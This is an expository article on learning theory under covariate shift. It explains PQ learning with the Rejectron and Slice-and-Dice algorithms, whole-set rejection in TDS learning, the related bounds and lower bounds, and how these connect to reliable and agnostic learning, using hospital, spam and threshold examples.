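# Rejecting single test points or whole test sets under arbitrary covariate shift

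## Predicting on data that differ from the training data

A classifier is a function that assigns one of two labels to an input. For example, it might label a patient's record "will respond to the treatment" or "will not respond". Learning theory usually assumes that a classifier's future inputs come from the same probability distribution as its training examples, but in practice the two distributions often differ. Stavropoulos's *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift* gives the example of two hospitals. Hospital A has patient records and treatment outcomes. Hospital B has only records and wants to use A's data to choose treatments for its own patients. B's patients may be older, or B may own different scanners, and nobody knows beforehand how much these differences matter.

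Since 2020, theorists have developed two kinds of guarantee for this situation, and both depend on letting the learning algorithm (the "learner") decline to predict. The learner can reject single inputs in PQ learning and a whole test set in testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning).

### The setting and its terms

Write P for the distribution of training inputs (A's records) and Q for the distribution of test inputs (B's records). An unknown function f gives every input x its correct label f(x). The learner receives a sample from P with labels and a sample from Q without labels, and it outputs a classifier h. What counts is the test error:

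err_Q(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ f(x) when x comes from Q.

P and Q can be related in any way. They may be equal, overlap in part or have no inputs in common, and an adversary may have picked Q. Labels from Q are unavailable. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a messaging platform whose training data are public messages but whose test data include private ones, which for privacy reasons nobody may read and label.

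Covariate shift means that the inputs follow different distributions at training and test time while the labelling rule f stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system that learned to spot abnormal lung scans from images taken before 2019. Scans of COVID-19 patients are new to it, but what makes a scan abnormal has not changed. If the law on illegal images changes, f changes for a filter that detects them, so this is not covariate shift.

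The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. If 50% of hospital A's patients and 80% of hospital B's are over 60, and no other event differs more in probability, the distance is 0.3. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no input in common.

No learner can recover an arbitrary f from a sample, so the theory also fixes a class C of candidate functions. The standard example is the class of halfspaces. A halfspace computes a weighted sum of the input's d coordinates (age, blood pressure and so on) and labels the input positive when the sum reaches a threshold. Geometrically, it labels points by which side of a hyperplane they lie on. When there is only one coordinate, the hyperplane is a cut-off value.

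The VC dimension of a class, d_VC, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "positive from t upward" it is 1, because no such rule can label the lower of two patients' values positive and the higher one negative. For intervals on a line it is 2, and for halfspaces in d coordinates it is d + 1. When P = Q and f belongs to C, a learner with n labelled examples can achieve an error of about d_VC/n, up to logarithmic factors, for any P.

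In the realizable setting, some function in C labels every point correctly under both P and Q. In the agnostic setting, there may be no such function, because the labels are noisy or the class is too simple. The benchmark is then the joint error λ, the smallest sum of training error and test error that a single function in C achieves. Suppose a cut-off of 5 mislabels 2% of A's records and 10% of B's, a cut-off of 6 mislabels 4% and 3%, and no other cut-off has a smaller sum. Then λ is 4% + 3% = 7%. In the realizable setting, λ is 0. The learner cannot compute λ because it has no labels from B.

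### Why a learner cannot answer everywhere

Consider a single blood value between 0 and 10. All of A's patients have values from 0 to 5, and all of them carry the label "negative". All of B's patients have values from 6 to 10. Two labelling rules fit everything that the learner can observe:

| | Values 0 to 5 (all of P) | Values 6 to 10 (all of Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule g: always negative | negative | negative |
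| Rule g′: positive from 5.5 upward | negative | positive |

Both rules are cut-offs, so the problem is realizable and the class has VC dimension 1, which makes it very easy by the usual standards of learning theory. But the labelled sample from A and the unlabelled sample from B look the same under g as under g′, however large they are. On each of B's patients, a classifier agrees with exactly one of the two rules, so its test errors under g and g′ add up to 1. At least one of these errors is therefore 1/2 or more, which is no better than tossing a coin.

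Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this kind of argument into theorems. (Domain adaptation means learning on P in order to predict on Q.) For suitable P and Q, and for every learner and all sample sizes, there is a labelling rule under which the test error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. To find out which extra assumptions would let the learner succeed, they examined covariate shift together with either the assumption that P and Q are hard to tell apart using the class C or the assumption that λ is small.

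Similar training and test inputs do not guarantee accurate predictions. Suppose twelve evenly spaced points on a line are numbered 0 to 11. The training distribution P is uniform on the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the test distribution Q is uniform on the even-numbered points. The class consists of thresholds that answer 1 below some t and 0 from t upward. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and the numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one, so the interval's probabilities under P and Q differ by at most 1/6. Adding more points with finer spacing makes this difference arbitrarily small. However, the training data include no even points, so they fit a rule that labels all even points 0 as well as one that labels them all 1. If the even points are all labeled 1, λ is 5/6, and no threshold does well on both P and Q.

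A small λ does not suffice either, and the same construction shows that a popular remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the test data, can fail. Let P spread over the interval from 0 to 1, with label 1 everywhere except on a stretch of length 2ε, where the label is 0. This stretch is followed by a last piece of length ε, again with label 1. Q lies entirely on this last piece, on points interleaved with those of P. The threshold that fits P best predicts 0 on the last piece, misclassifying P's examples there. Reweighting the training sample to resemble Q makes the last piece dominate, which changes the prediction there to 1. This cuts the test error from 1 to almost 0 if Q's true labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to almost 1 if they are 0. Both cases are consistent with the data, and in both λ is at most about 2ε.

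Assuming covariate shift therefore helps much less than its popularity suggests. The assumption relates the labels of P and Q only at inputs that occur in both samples, and in a large domain few inputs do. Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples would show the same thing if every point of Q had some tiny probability under P. Ben-David and Urner later found, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that the necessary sample sizes grow without bound as the domain grows, even with very strong assumptions about how P and Q are related and a small class that contains a perfect classifier for Q.

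Prediction can also fail when P covers the whole domain. A classifier trained on a finite sample usually errs on some inputs, say one in a thousand under P. If Q contains only those inputs, the test error is 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an adversary needs to find only one mistake and can then repeat it. A new disease can have the same effect without an adversary, if it leads to many similar scans that each look normal.

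### Bounds based on distance, and their limits

For a long time the main response was to assume that P and Q are close in a sense suited to the class. In 2006 Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved the first bound of this kind, and Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced the distance that later work uses most, the discrepancy distance. For a class C it is

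disc(P, Q) = the maximum, over all pairs f₁, f₂ in C, of | Pr_P[f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)] − Pr_Q[f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)] |.

Every classifier h in C then satisfies

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + disc(P, Q) + λ.

To prove the bound, let f* be the function in C that achieves λ. On Q, h can err only where it disagrees with f* or where f* errs. The disagreement between h and f* under Q exceeds their disagreement under P by at most disc(P, Q). Under P, they disagree only where at least one of them errs, which has probability at most err_P(h) + err_P(f*). The errors of f* under P and Q sum to λ.

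An experiment in the 2006 work illustrates why all three terms matter. It adapted a tagger, a program that labels words by grammatical function, from the *Wall Street Journal* to biomedical abstracts. Projecting the data onto random directions reduced the estimated distance between the two sources from 1.796 to 0.223, on a scale that ends at 2. But the tagging error rose from 0.253 to 0.561 because the projection also destroyed information the tagger relied on. A representation designed to keep that information had a distance of 0.211 and an error of 0.216. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly warns that training neural networks to learn features on which P and Q look alike can lower the discrepancy while raising λ, and cannot create labels where the source has none.

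These bounds did not lead to efficient algorithms, because a learner cannot efficiently check that the distance is small. For total variation distance, testing whether two distributions are close takes a number of samples exponential in d even in simple cases, as Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) note in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. Discrepancy needs far fewer samples, a number that depends on the VC dimension, but its definition ranges over all pairs of functions in the class, and the known algorithms take exponential time even for halfspaces. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that for halfspaces even distinguishing a discrepancy near 1 from one near 0 is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless the complexity classes P and NP are equal. A large discrepancy amounts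 to a halfspace that separates the training sample from the test sample almost perfectly, and finding a halfspace that fits most of a set of imperfectly separable points is a classic hard problem. A learner also generally cannot estimate the λ term without test labels, as Stavropoulos (2026) stresses in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*.

### Two ways to refuse

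The impossibility argument assumes that the learner must make a prediction on every input. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitating an expert's actions, concludes that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either structural assumptions or permission to abstain. In the blood-value example, a learner that abstains for values above 5 makes no error under either g or g′.

An example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows how a learner can refuse selectively. Suppose that the positive patients are exactly those whose value lies in some unknown interval. If the training sample contains positives, everything between the lowest and the highest of them is certainly positive, and everything beyond the nearest negative on either side is certainly negative. Only the two gaps in between are uncertain, so the learner avoids all errors by refusing to predict there. If the sample contains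 only negatives, the interval must lie within one of the gaps between neighbouring training points. The learner can then refuse every gap that holds more than k test points and answer "negative" elsewhere, making at most k errors. It needs the unlabelled test data for this step, to count the test points in each gap.

PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, generalises this pointwise refusal. The learner outputs a selective classifier, which pairs a classifier with a selector that decides for each input whether to predict or abstain. Hospital B might get predictions for most of its patients and a list of the remaining records for a doctor to judge. In TDS learning, the model of Klivans and colleagues, the learner either rejects B's records as a whole or accepts them and outputs a classifier with low error on them. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse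 and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, call this criterion much coarser. If a new scanner spoils a tenth of B's records, a pointwise learner may abstain on that tenth, while a whole-set learner that cannot guarantee low error on that tenth has to reject all the records.

A learner that always refuses never makes a mistake, but it is useless. To rule this out, both theories limit refusals on data from P. No learner could meet such a limit under Q, since in the blood-value example every one of B's patients calls for refusal. A PQ learner must have a low rejection rate η, the probability that its selector abstains on a fresh input from P. A TDS learner must accept with high probability when Q equals P.

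How much of Q a learner can answer then depends on how much of Q lies outside the support of P. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) quantifies this for a learner that must answer on at least a share β of Q, with an error rate of at most α among its answers, and that makes no errors where P has data. Such a learner can succeed whatever the true labels are only if the part of Q without support in P has probability at most 1 − (1 − α)β, regardless of sample size. For β = 90% and α = 5%, the limit is 14.5%. At that limit, the learner answers correctly on the 85.5% that P covers and must guess on another 4.5% to reach 90%. If all those guesses are wrong, the error rate among its answers is exactly 5%.

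## Rejecting single points: PQ learning and the Rejectron algorithm

A PQ learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled examples from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of accepted inputs. The selector predicts h(x) when x is in S and abstains otherwise.

### The definition

Two probabilities measure how well the learner has done:

η = the probability that x is not in S, when x comes from P

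err_Q(h, S) = the probability that x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x), when x comes from Q.

In the definition by Goldwasser and colleagues, a learner PQ-learns the class C if, for every P, every Q and every f in C,

η + err_Q(h, S) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The probability is over the draw of the two samples. The learner must run in polynomial time and succeed with a number of examples polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. Klivans and colleagues bound each of the two quantities by ε, which changes ε by at most a factor of 2.

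The error is a share of all test points, not of the answered ones. If err_Q(h, S) is 1% and S contains only 2% of Q, half of the answers may be wrong. Hospital B can detect this, because it needs no labels to estimate the share of its patients that the selector rejects.

The definition counts errors on Q because B's patients are the ones who receive the predictions. It counts rejections on P because no learner can promise few rejections on Q, as the blood-value example showed. A small η still limits the rejections on Q. "The selector rejects x" is an event, so its probabilities under P and Q differ by at most the total variation distance TV(P, Q). Therefore

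Pr_Q[x is not in S] ≤ η + TV(P, Q).

In the earlier example with patients over 60, the distance was 0.3, so with η = 1% the selector rejects at most 31% of B's patients. If P and Q have no inputs in common, the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't limit how many points the selector can reject.

This bound can be very loose even when P and Q overlap. Suppose a classifier must tell edible mushrooms from inedible ones. The training data cover 100 species in equal shares. The test data cover ten species in equal shares, nine familiar and one new. These ten species make up all of Q but only 9% of P, so the distance is 0.91. Yet a selector with η = 0 can reject only the new species, which is 10% of Q.

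A second lemma from Goldwasser and colleagues handles such cases. Take the inputs on which Q is at most r times P, for some number r. The rejected inputs among them have probability at most η under P, so they have probability at most r·η under Q:

Pr_Q[x is not in S and Q(x) ≤ r·P(x)] ≤ r·η.

Each familiar mushroom species is ten times as common under Q as under P, so r = 10. A selector with η = 0.1% therefore rejects familiar species in at most 1% of test cases.

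A PQ learner can also handle several test distributions. Suppose hospital A wants a single selective classifier for its own patients and those of k other hospitals. It gives the learner a test sample drawn in equal parts from all k + 1 hospitals and asks for ε/(k + 1) instead of ε. The error on the mixture is the average of the k + 1 separate errors, so the sum of these errors and η is at most ε.

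### The algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such learners exist by constructing one, which they named Rejectron. A prediction h(x) is doubtful if some other function in C fits the training data equally well and gives x the other label. Rejectron looks for such rivals, but it acts on one only if the rival disagrees with h on many test points. It works as follows:

1. Fit h, the function in C with the fewest errors on the training sample. In the realizable setting, h makes none. Accept all inputs for now.
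2. Search C for the function c with the highest score, where the score is the share of test points that are still accepted and on which c and h disagree, minus Λ times the share of training points on which they disagree.
3. If the highest score is at most ε, stop and output h with the current set of accepted inputs.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, whether or not it occurs in a sample, and return to step 2.

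The weight Λ is n + 1. If c disagrees with h on even one of the n training points, this subtracts at least (n + 1)/n from its score. That is more than 1, while the first term is at most 1, so the score is negative. But h itself is in C and has a score of 0. The winner of the search therefore always agrees with h on the entire training sample, and Rejectron never rejects a training point. (With noisy labels, a smaller weight is better.)

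Step 2 amounts to fitting a function in C to an artificial data set. This set contains Λ copies of each training point, labeled by h, and one copy of each accepted test point, with the opposite of h's label. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the function in C with the fewest errors on this set also has the highest score. Finding that function can be computationally hard.

*Learning When to Stop* calls the rivals "validators" and extends Rejectron to a learner that imitates an expert over a sequence of H steps, such as a car that learns to drive from recordings. The learner continues while all validators would take the same action and stops at the first disagreement. One could also run Rejectron separately at every step, but the number of training recordings needed would grow with H². With validators for whole sequences, that number need not grow with H if the total loss over a sequence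 stays bounded.

### An example on a line

Suppose the training sample contains negative patients with blood values spread from 1 to 4 and positive patients with values spread from 6 to 9. There are 100 test points, and ε is 5%. Rejectron's decisions depend on the class:

| Test points | Class of thresholds | Class of intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 40 within the two training groups | accepted | accepted |
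| 30 between 5 and 6 | rejected in round 1 | rejected in round 1 |
| 20 between 4 and 5 | rejected in round 2 | rejected in round 2 |
| 10 near 20 | accepted as positive | rejected in round 1 |

The first case uses thresholds, which are rules of the form "positive from t upward", and h has its cut-off at 5. Any cut-off above 4 and up to 6 fits the training data. A cut-off at 6 disagrees with h on the 30 test points between 5 and 6, so it scores 30%. A cut-off just above 4 disagrees on 20 points and scores 20%. Rejectron selects the first rival and rejects everything between 5 and 6, then selects the second in the next round and rejects everything between 4 and 5. After that, no remaining rival disagrees with h on any accepted test point. Rejectron accepts the points near 20, although they are far from all training data, because every threshold that fits the data labels them positive.

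Now let C consist of intervals, and let h be the interval from 5 to 9. The training data do not determine where the positive range ends. An interval from 6 to 25 fits them as well as h does, but it disagrees with h on the 30 test points between 5 and 6 and the 10 near 20. Rejectron rejects all 40 in the first round.

Whether Rejectron rejects the test points between 4 and 6 also depends on how many there are. If C consists of thresholds and only three of the 100 points had fallen there, no rival would have scored above 5%. Rejectron would have accepted those three with h's labels and made at most three errors.

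Pointwise rejection is therefore different from outlier detection. An outlier detector uses only the inputs, so it would flag the points near 20 for either class and might accept the points near 5, which lie in the middle of the data. Rejectron's decision depends on whether the training labels and the class together determine a point's label. If f is an interval but the user has chosen the class of thresholds, the points near 20 may all get the wrong label, and the guarantee does not apply because f is not in C.

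Training a classifier to tell P from Q does not solve the problem either. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) gives an example with halfspaces whose hyperplane passes through the origin. The training inputs are u and −u, and the test inputs are v and −v, in a different direction. Every such halfspace separates u from −u and v from −v, so none separates the training inputs from the test inputs. But the learner cannot infer the labels of v and −v from those of u and −u, so it has to reject both test inputs. Rejectron rejects them because some halfspace agrees with h on u and −u and disagrees with it on v and −v.

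Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a variant, URejectron, that chooses S without using any labels. It searches for pairs of functions in C that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test points, and it rejects the points where they disagree. The resulting S can be used with any classifier from C that fits the training data, and the method also works with more than two labels. However, the search is harder, and the variant can reject points needlessly. In the example with thresholds, cut-offs at 10 and 25 both label all training inputs negative, but they disagree at 20. URejectron therefore rejects the points near 20, although the training labels rule out both cut-offs.

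### Why the error and the rejection rate are small

The bound on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true function f is unknown, but it is in C and agrees with h on the whole training sample, so every search includes it as a candidate. Its score is the share of test points that Rejectron accepts and h mislabels. When Rejectron stops, no candidate scores above ε, so errors on accepted points make up at most ε of the test sample. This bound holds with certainty for any test sample.

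Each round before the last rejects more than a fraction ε of the test points, so the number of such rounds, T, is less than 1/ε. T matters for the rejection rate because the selector consists of h and T rivals, and a selector built from many functions can overfit by accepting all the training points but still rejecting many fresh points from P.

To bound this risk, draw 2n points from P and split them at random into a training half and a fresh half. If a fixed selector rejects m of the 2n points, the chance that all m land in the fresh half is at most 2^(−m). Sauer's lemma, a standard result about the VC dimension, limits the number of ways in which functions in C can label 2n points to (2n)^d_VC. With T + 1 functions there are at most (2n)^(d_VC·(T + 1)) combinations, and so at most that many different selectors. The chance that any of them spares the training half and rejects a share η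 of the fresh half is then at most

(2n)^(d_VC·(T + 1)) · 2^(−ηn).

This is tiny once ηn is somewhat larger than d_VC·(T + 1)·log₂(2n). Since T is below 1/ε, the rejection rate is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

d_VC/(n·ε).

A smaller ε thus means fewer errors but more rounds, a more complex selector and more rejections. The two bounds are equal when ε = d_VC/(n·ε), that is, when

ε = √(d_VC/n).

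In the exact theorem, the error on fresh points from Q is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate is at most ε*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8·d_VC·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

When P = Q, an ordinary learner that never abstains achieves an error of about d_VC/n. For d_VC = 10 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.01%, while √(d_VC/n) is 1%. Reducing the square root to 0.01% would take a billion labelled examples. The constants are also large. In this example, with δ = 5%, ε* is about 10%, so the theorem guarantees only that the learner rejects at most about 10% of P and mislabels at most about 20% of Q.

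The user can also make the two bounds unequal. In the same example, again without constants and logarithms, setting ε to 0.1% keeps the errors on the given test points below 0.1% but allows a rejection rate of about 10%. Setting ε to 10% swaps the two bounds.

### The lower bound

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the square root is unavoidable for some classes. In their construction, the inputs are whole numbers, and each function in C is positive on exactly d_VC of them. P is uniform on the numbers from 1 to 8n, and Q is uniform on the first k of them, where k = √(8·d_VC·n). The function f is positive on d_VC of these k numbers, chosen at random.

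With d_VC = 10 and n = 100,000, P covers 800,000 numbers and Q about 2,800. A training sample from P contains at most about an eighth of Q's numbers on average. With probability at least 1/2, at least half of Q's numbers and at least half of the ten positives are missing from the sample. The learner has no way to tell the missing numbers apart, so it may as well treat them all alike:

- If it rejects them, it rejects at least 1,400 of P's 800,000 numbers, or 0.18%.
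- If it labels them negative, it misses at least five positives among Q's 2,800 numbers, which is also 0.18%.
- If it labels them positive, it is wrong on nearly half of Q.

In general, the best option has a loss of √(d_VC/(32n)), which matches the upper bound up to constants and logarithms. This is because Q concentrates on a small region. A few unseen positives have little effect under P, where each number has probability 1/800,000, but a much larger effect under Q, where each has probability 1/2,800.

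More unlabelled test data would not help, even if it revealed Q completely, because Q does not depend on f. But the construction uses a different P and Q for each n, so it leaves open whether the error could fall faster for a fixed P and Q as n grows.

### A test set chosen by an adversary

So far the test points were drawn independently from Q, but Rejectron also has a guarantee for a test set that an adversary has tampered with. First, the learner fits h on n labelled examples from P. Then n true test points are drawn, also from P. The adversary knows both samples, f, h and the learner's code, and can replace any number of the true test points with any others. The learner sees the unlabelled test set only after these replacements, and then chooses S.

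With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the adversary does, the errors make up at most ε* of the altered test set, and S excludes at most a share ε* of the true one. In this setting

ε* = √(2·d_VC·log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n,

or about 6% for d_VC = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%. Genuine test points that Rejectron wrongly rejects therefore make up at most 6% of the test set. If the adversary replaces 20% of the points, Rejectron rejects at most 26% in total.

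The proof needs almost nothing new, because the error bound already held for every test sample and the bound on rejections covers all possible selectors at once, including whichever one the adversary causes Rejectron to choose. An adversary cannot succeed by finding one mistake of h and submitting it thousands of times, because the copies give f a high score and Rejectron keeps running while they remain accepted.

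The guarantee covers only the test set the learner has seen. A reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues objected that an adversary with access to h would probably also have access to S and could choose points inside it. Such an attack can succeed because S may contain regions where h is wrong but few test points fell. To prevent this, the learner would have to rerun Rejectron on each new batch before releasing its answers.

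The same reviewer doubted that unlabelled data from Q are realistic when the shift is natural, because the developer would have to suspect that P is unrepresentative, collect data from Q and then leave them unlabelled. Privacy rules can produce this situation, as on the messaging platform. Goldwasser and colleagues add that some applications classify inputs in batches anyway, and that others can benefit from running Rejectron afterwards. For example, an image filter that must decide at once can still run Rejectron every night and send the rejected images to a human. They also warn against using PQ learning in place of better data. If a face classifier was trained mostly on light-skinned people, rejecting dark-skinned people more often can harm them too, and it is better to collect a more diverse training sample.

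### Earlier kinds of abstention

Goldwasser and colleagues trace selective classification back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Most later work, under names such as "classification with a reject option", keeps Chow's assumption that P = Q. Under this assumption, a point is doubtful mainly because its label is noisy or it lies near the boundary between the classes. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares two ways to judge such classifiers. One is to penalise each abstention. The other is to maximise coverage, the probability of an answer, while keeping the error on answered points below a target. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses how much coverage a learner must give up to reach a given accuracy when labels contain no noise.

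Maximising coverage makes sense when P = Q, but under arbitrary shift no learner can guarantee any coverage on Q. The older methods also choose S before seeing any test points, so Q can concentrate on a single misclassified point in S.

A learner could avoid this by never making a mistake on an accepted point. "Reliable and probably useful" learning requires this. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) introduced it for a learner whose teacher breaks a complicated concept into simpler ones and teaches one per lesson. The learner may answer "I don't know", but only rarely, and it must never be wrong, because an error in one lesson could spoil the lessons that build on it.

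This demand turned out to be too strict. Kivinen showed in 1990 that a learner needs exponentially many examples to meet it even for rectangles, with P = Q and both uniform. For example, if the positive inputs form an interval and every training example is negative, the interval could lie in any gap in the sample. A learner that must never err then has to reject every input outside the training sample, which for a continuous P means a rejection rate of 100%. Rejectron tolerates an error of ε, so it can accept gaps that hold few test points.

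A conservative classifier can also ignore the class C and compare P and Q directly, if the learner knows both. It accepts x when Q(x) ≤ P(x)/ε and rejects it otherwise. On rejected inputs, P is less than ε times Q, so the rejection rate under P is below ε. On accepted inputs, Q is at most 1/ε times P, so the error of h under Q is at most err_P(h)/ε. Both bounds also hold for a softer rule that accepts x with probability min(1, P(x)/(ε·Q(x))). If h has an error of about d_VC/n on P, setting ε = √(d_VC/n) makes both bounds about √(d_VC/n), which is Rejectron's rate.

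In practice, the learner has only samples, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that these do not reveal the ratio. For example, P and Q could both be uniform over the whole domain, or a random split could divide the domain into halves, with P uniform on one and Q on the other. The samples look the same in both cases until some input occurs twice, which takes about as many draws as the square root of the domain's size, or roughly 10¹⁵ for inputs with 100 binary features. Rejectron avoids the problem because it estimates only how often functions in C disagree, and a number of examples that depends on d_VC is enough for that.

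Comparing distributions can also cause needless rejections. If every patient record carries a date, all of B's new records differ from all of A's old ones, so the ratio rule rejects every new record. Rejectron ignores the date if no function in C uses it.

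## How hard pointwise rejection is to compute

The bounds on Rejectron's errors and rejections depend on the number of examples, but its running time depends on step 2, the search for the rival with the highest score. Trying every function in C always works, but C usually contains far too many. For example, a conjunction is an AND of Boolean variables or their negations, such as "smoker AND NOT diabetic", and 100 variables allow 3¹⁰⁰ conjunctions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, notes that a learner with exponential time needs only a polynomial number of examples to learn even the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size.

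Goldwasser and colleagues left the search to an oracle, a subroutine that solves some task by unspecified means and whose calls each count as one step. A reduction from task A to task B is an algorithm that solves A with polynomially many calls to an oracle for B. A fast algorithm for B can replace the oracle, which gives a fast algorithm for A. Therefore, if A has no fast algorithm, B has none either.

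### Why Rejectron's search is learning with noise

Theorists compare learning tasks with two standard ones, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning and agnostic learning. In PAC learning, P equals Q, the setting is realizable, and the learner must find a classifier with error at most ε in polynomial time. In agnostic learning, the labels can be arbitrary, and the learner's error may exceed that of the best function in C by at most ε.

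Step 1 of Rejectron is PAC learning, but step 2 is agnostic learning. Step 2 uses an artificial data set that gives each accepted test point the opposite of h's label. This label is wrong wherever h is right, so usually no function in C fits the whole set, and Rejectron must find the function in C that makes the fewest errors.

If some halfspace fits all the labelled examples, linear programming can find one in polynomial time, because each example is a linear inequality in the unknown weights. But Servedio reports that if the best halfspace fits only 99% of the examples, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one that fits even 51%, unless P = NP. This remains true even when a conjunction fits the 99%.

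### Reliable learning

Kalai and Kanade's *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* showed that PQ learning does not need the full power of an agnostic learner. It needs only a reliable learner, which must cope with noisy labels but has to avoid just one kind of error. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour (2012), in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, introduced this task for applications such as spam filters, where deleting a genuine email is much worse than letting spam through. For a classifier h, let

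false⁺(h) = the probability that h predicts "positive" and the label is negative

false⁻(h) = the probability that h predicts "negative" and the label is positive.

A positive reliable learner must output, for any distribution of labelled examples, a classifier h with

false⁺(h) ≤ ε and false⁻(h) ≤ opt₊ + ε,

where opt₊ is the smallest false⁻ among the functions in C that have no false positives at all. Suppose that 40% of all mail is spam and that, among the rules in C that never flag a genuine email, the best one misses a quarter of the spam. Then opt₊ is 10%. With ε = 1%, the wrongly flagged emails may make up 1% of all mail and the missed spam 11%. For a negative reliable learner, the two kinds of error trade places. A class is reliably learnable if it has learners of both kinds.

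Reliable learning is at least as hard as PAC learning. If a function in C labels every example correctly, then opt₊ is 0, so a reliable learner's total error is at most 2ε.

It is also no harder than agnostic learning, which Kalai and colleagues proved by adding noise to the labels. They keep each positive label with probability 1/2 + ε/4, change it to negative otherwise, and run an agnostic learner on the result. Predicting "positive" is always an error on a point that was originally negative. On an originally positive point, both predictions are wrong about half the time, and the error rate of "positive" is only ε/2 lower. A false positive therefore increases the expected error 2/ε times as much as a false negative does, and an agnostic learner with accuracy ε²/2 has to avoid false positives almost entirely.

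### Slice-and-Dice

The algorithm of Kalai and Kanade, called Slice-and-Dice, turns a reliable learner into a PQ learner:

1. Train a classifier c on the labelled examples from P. The reliable learner can do this, since it is also a PAC learner.
2. Slice the inputs into those that c labels negative and those that c labels positive.
3. For the negative slice, build an artificial data set. Half of it consists of training points from the slice with their true labels, which are nearly all negative. The other half consists of the slice's accepted test points, all labelled positive.
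4. Run the positive reliable learner on this set, and reject every input in the slice that the new classifier labels positive. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a new classifier labels less than a share ε/2 of the remaining test points positive, or until the slice holds at most a share ε of Q.
5. Treat the positive slice in the same way with the negative reliable learner. Here the test points get the label "negative", and the algorithm rejects what the new classifiers label negative.
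6. Predict c(x) on all inputs that are still accepted.

If a slice contains less than a share ε of P, the algorithm rejects all of it at once.

In the previous section's threshold example, c has its cut-off at 5. The negative slice contains training points from 1 to 4 and 20 test points between 4 and 5. Moving the cut-off to just above 4 labels these 20 test points positive without changing the label of any training point, so the algorithm rejects everything between 4 and 5. In the positive slice, it rejects everything between 5 and 6. It accepts the points near 20, so its result matches Rejectron's.

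Slicing matters because it leaves only one kind of label noise. Rejectron's data set contains both wrong positive and wrong negative labels. In the negative slice, every test point has the label "positive", so no prediction on a test point can be a false positive. The true function f makes no false positives on the training points either, because their labels come from f. So f is one of the functions that define opt₊, and the reliable learner must label nearly as many test points positive as f does. When the learner labels less than an ε/2 fraction of the remaining test points positive, f labels at most an ε fraction of them positive. Since c labels the whole slice negative, it errs on exactly the points that f labels positive.

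Slicing also solves the earlier problem with the inputs u, −u, v and −v. Each slice contains only one of u and −u and only one of v and −v, and a halfspace through the origin can separate the two inputs in a slice.

The rejection rate stays low because the reliable learner makes few false positives, and nearly all training points in the negative slice are negative. Each round rejects at least a share ε/2 of the slice's remaining test points, so there are at most M = (2/ε)·ln(1/ε) rounds, or about 120 for ε = 5%. The algorithm runs the reliable learner with accuracy ε/(2M), here about 0.02%, so the points that c labels correctly but the algorithm rejects make up at most a share ε of P. The algorithm may also reject training points that c mislabels, but these are rare. Choosing smaller constants brings the total error and the total rejection rate below ε.

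Kalai and Kanade suggest ways to build the reliable learner from standard software, such as giving negative examples a very high weight or predicting "positive" only where a classifier is most confident. These are heuristics, and the guarantee holds only if the resulting learner is reliable.

### From a PQ learner to a reliable learner

Kalai and Kanade proved the converse, that a PQ learner for C also yields a reliable learner for C. The reliable learner therefore cannot be replaced with something essentially weaker, such as a PAC learner.

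In the spam filter example, suppose no rule in C fits the labels perfectly. Let P be the distribution of genuine emails and Q the distribution of spam, and let c* be the best rule in C that never flags a genuine email. Since c* labels all of P negative, the genuine emails are a noiseless training sample for c*, even though c* is unknown. The PQ learner receives this sample as training data and the spam as unlabelled test data. The filter then flags every email on which the learner's selective classifier abstains or predicts "positive".

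This filter flags few genuine emails, because a PQ learner rejects little of P. It must also make few errors on P, which can be ensured by mixing some genuine emails into the test data. If the filter lets a spam email through, either c* would have let it through too, an error already counted in opt₊, or the selective classifier disagrees with c* on an accepted test point, which happens with probability at most ε.

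So the two tasks are equivalent up to polynomial factors in running time and sample size. The proof also shows that PQ learning is no easier when all training labels are the same, because the PQ learner in this construction receives only negative examples.

### Between PAC and agnostic learning

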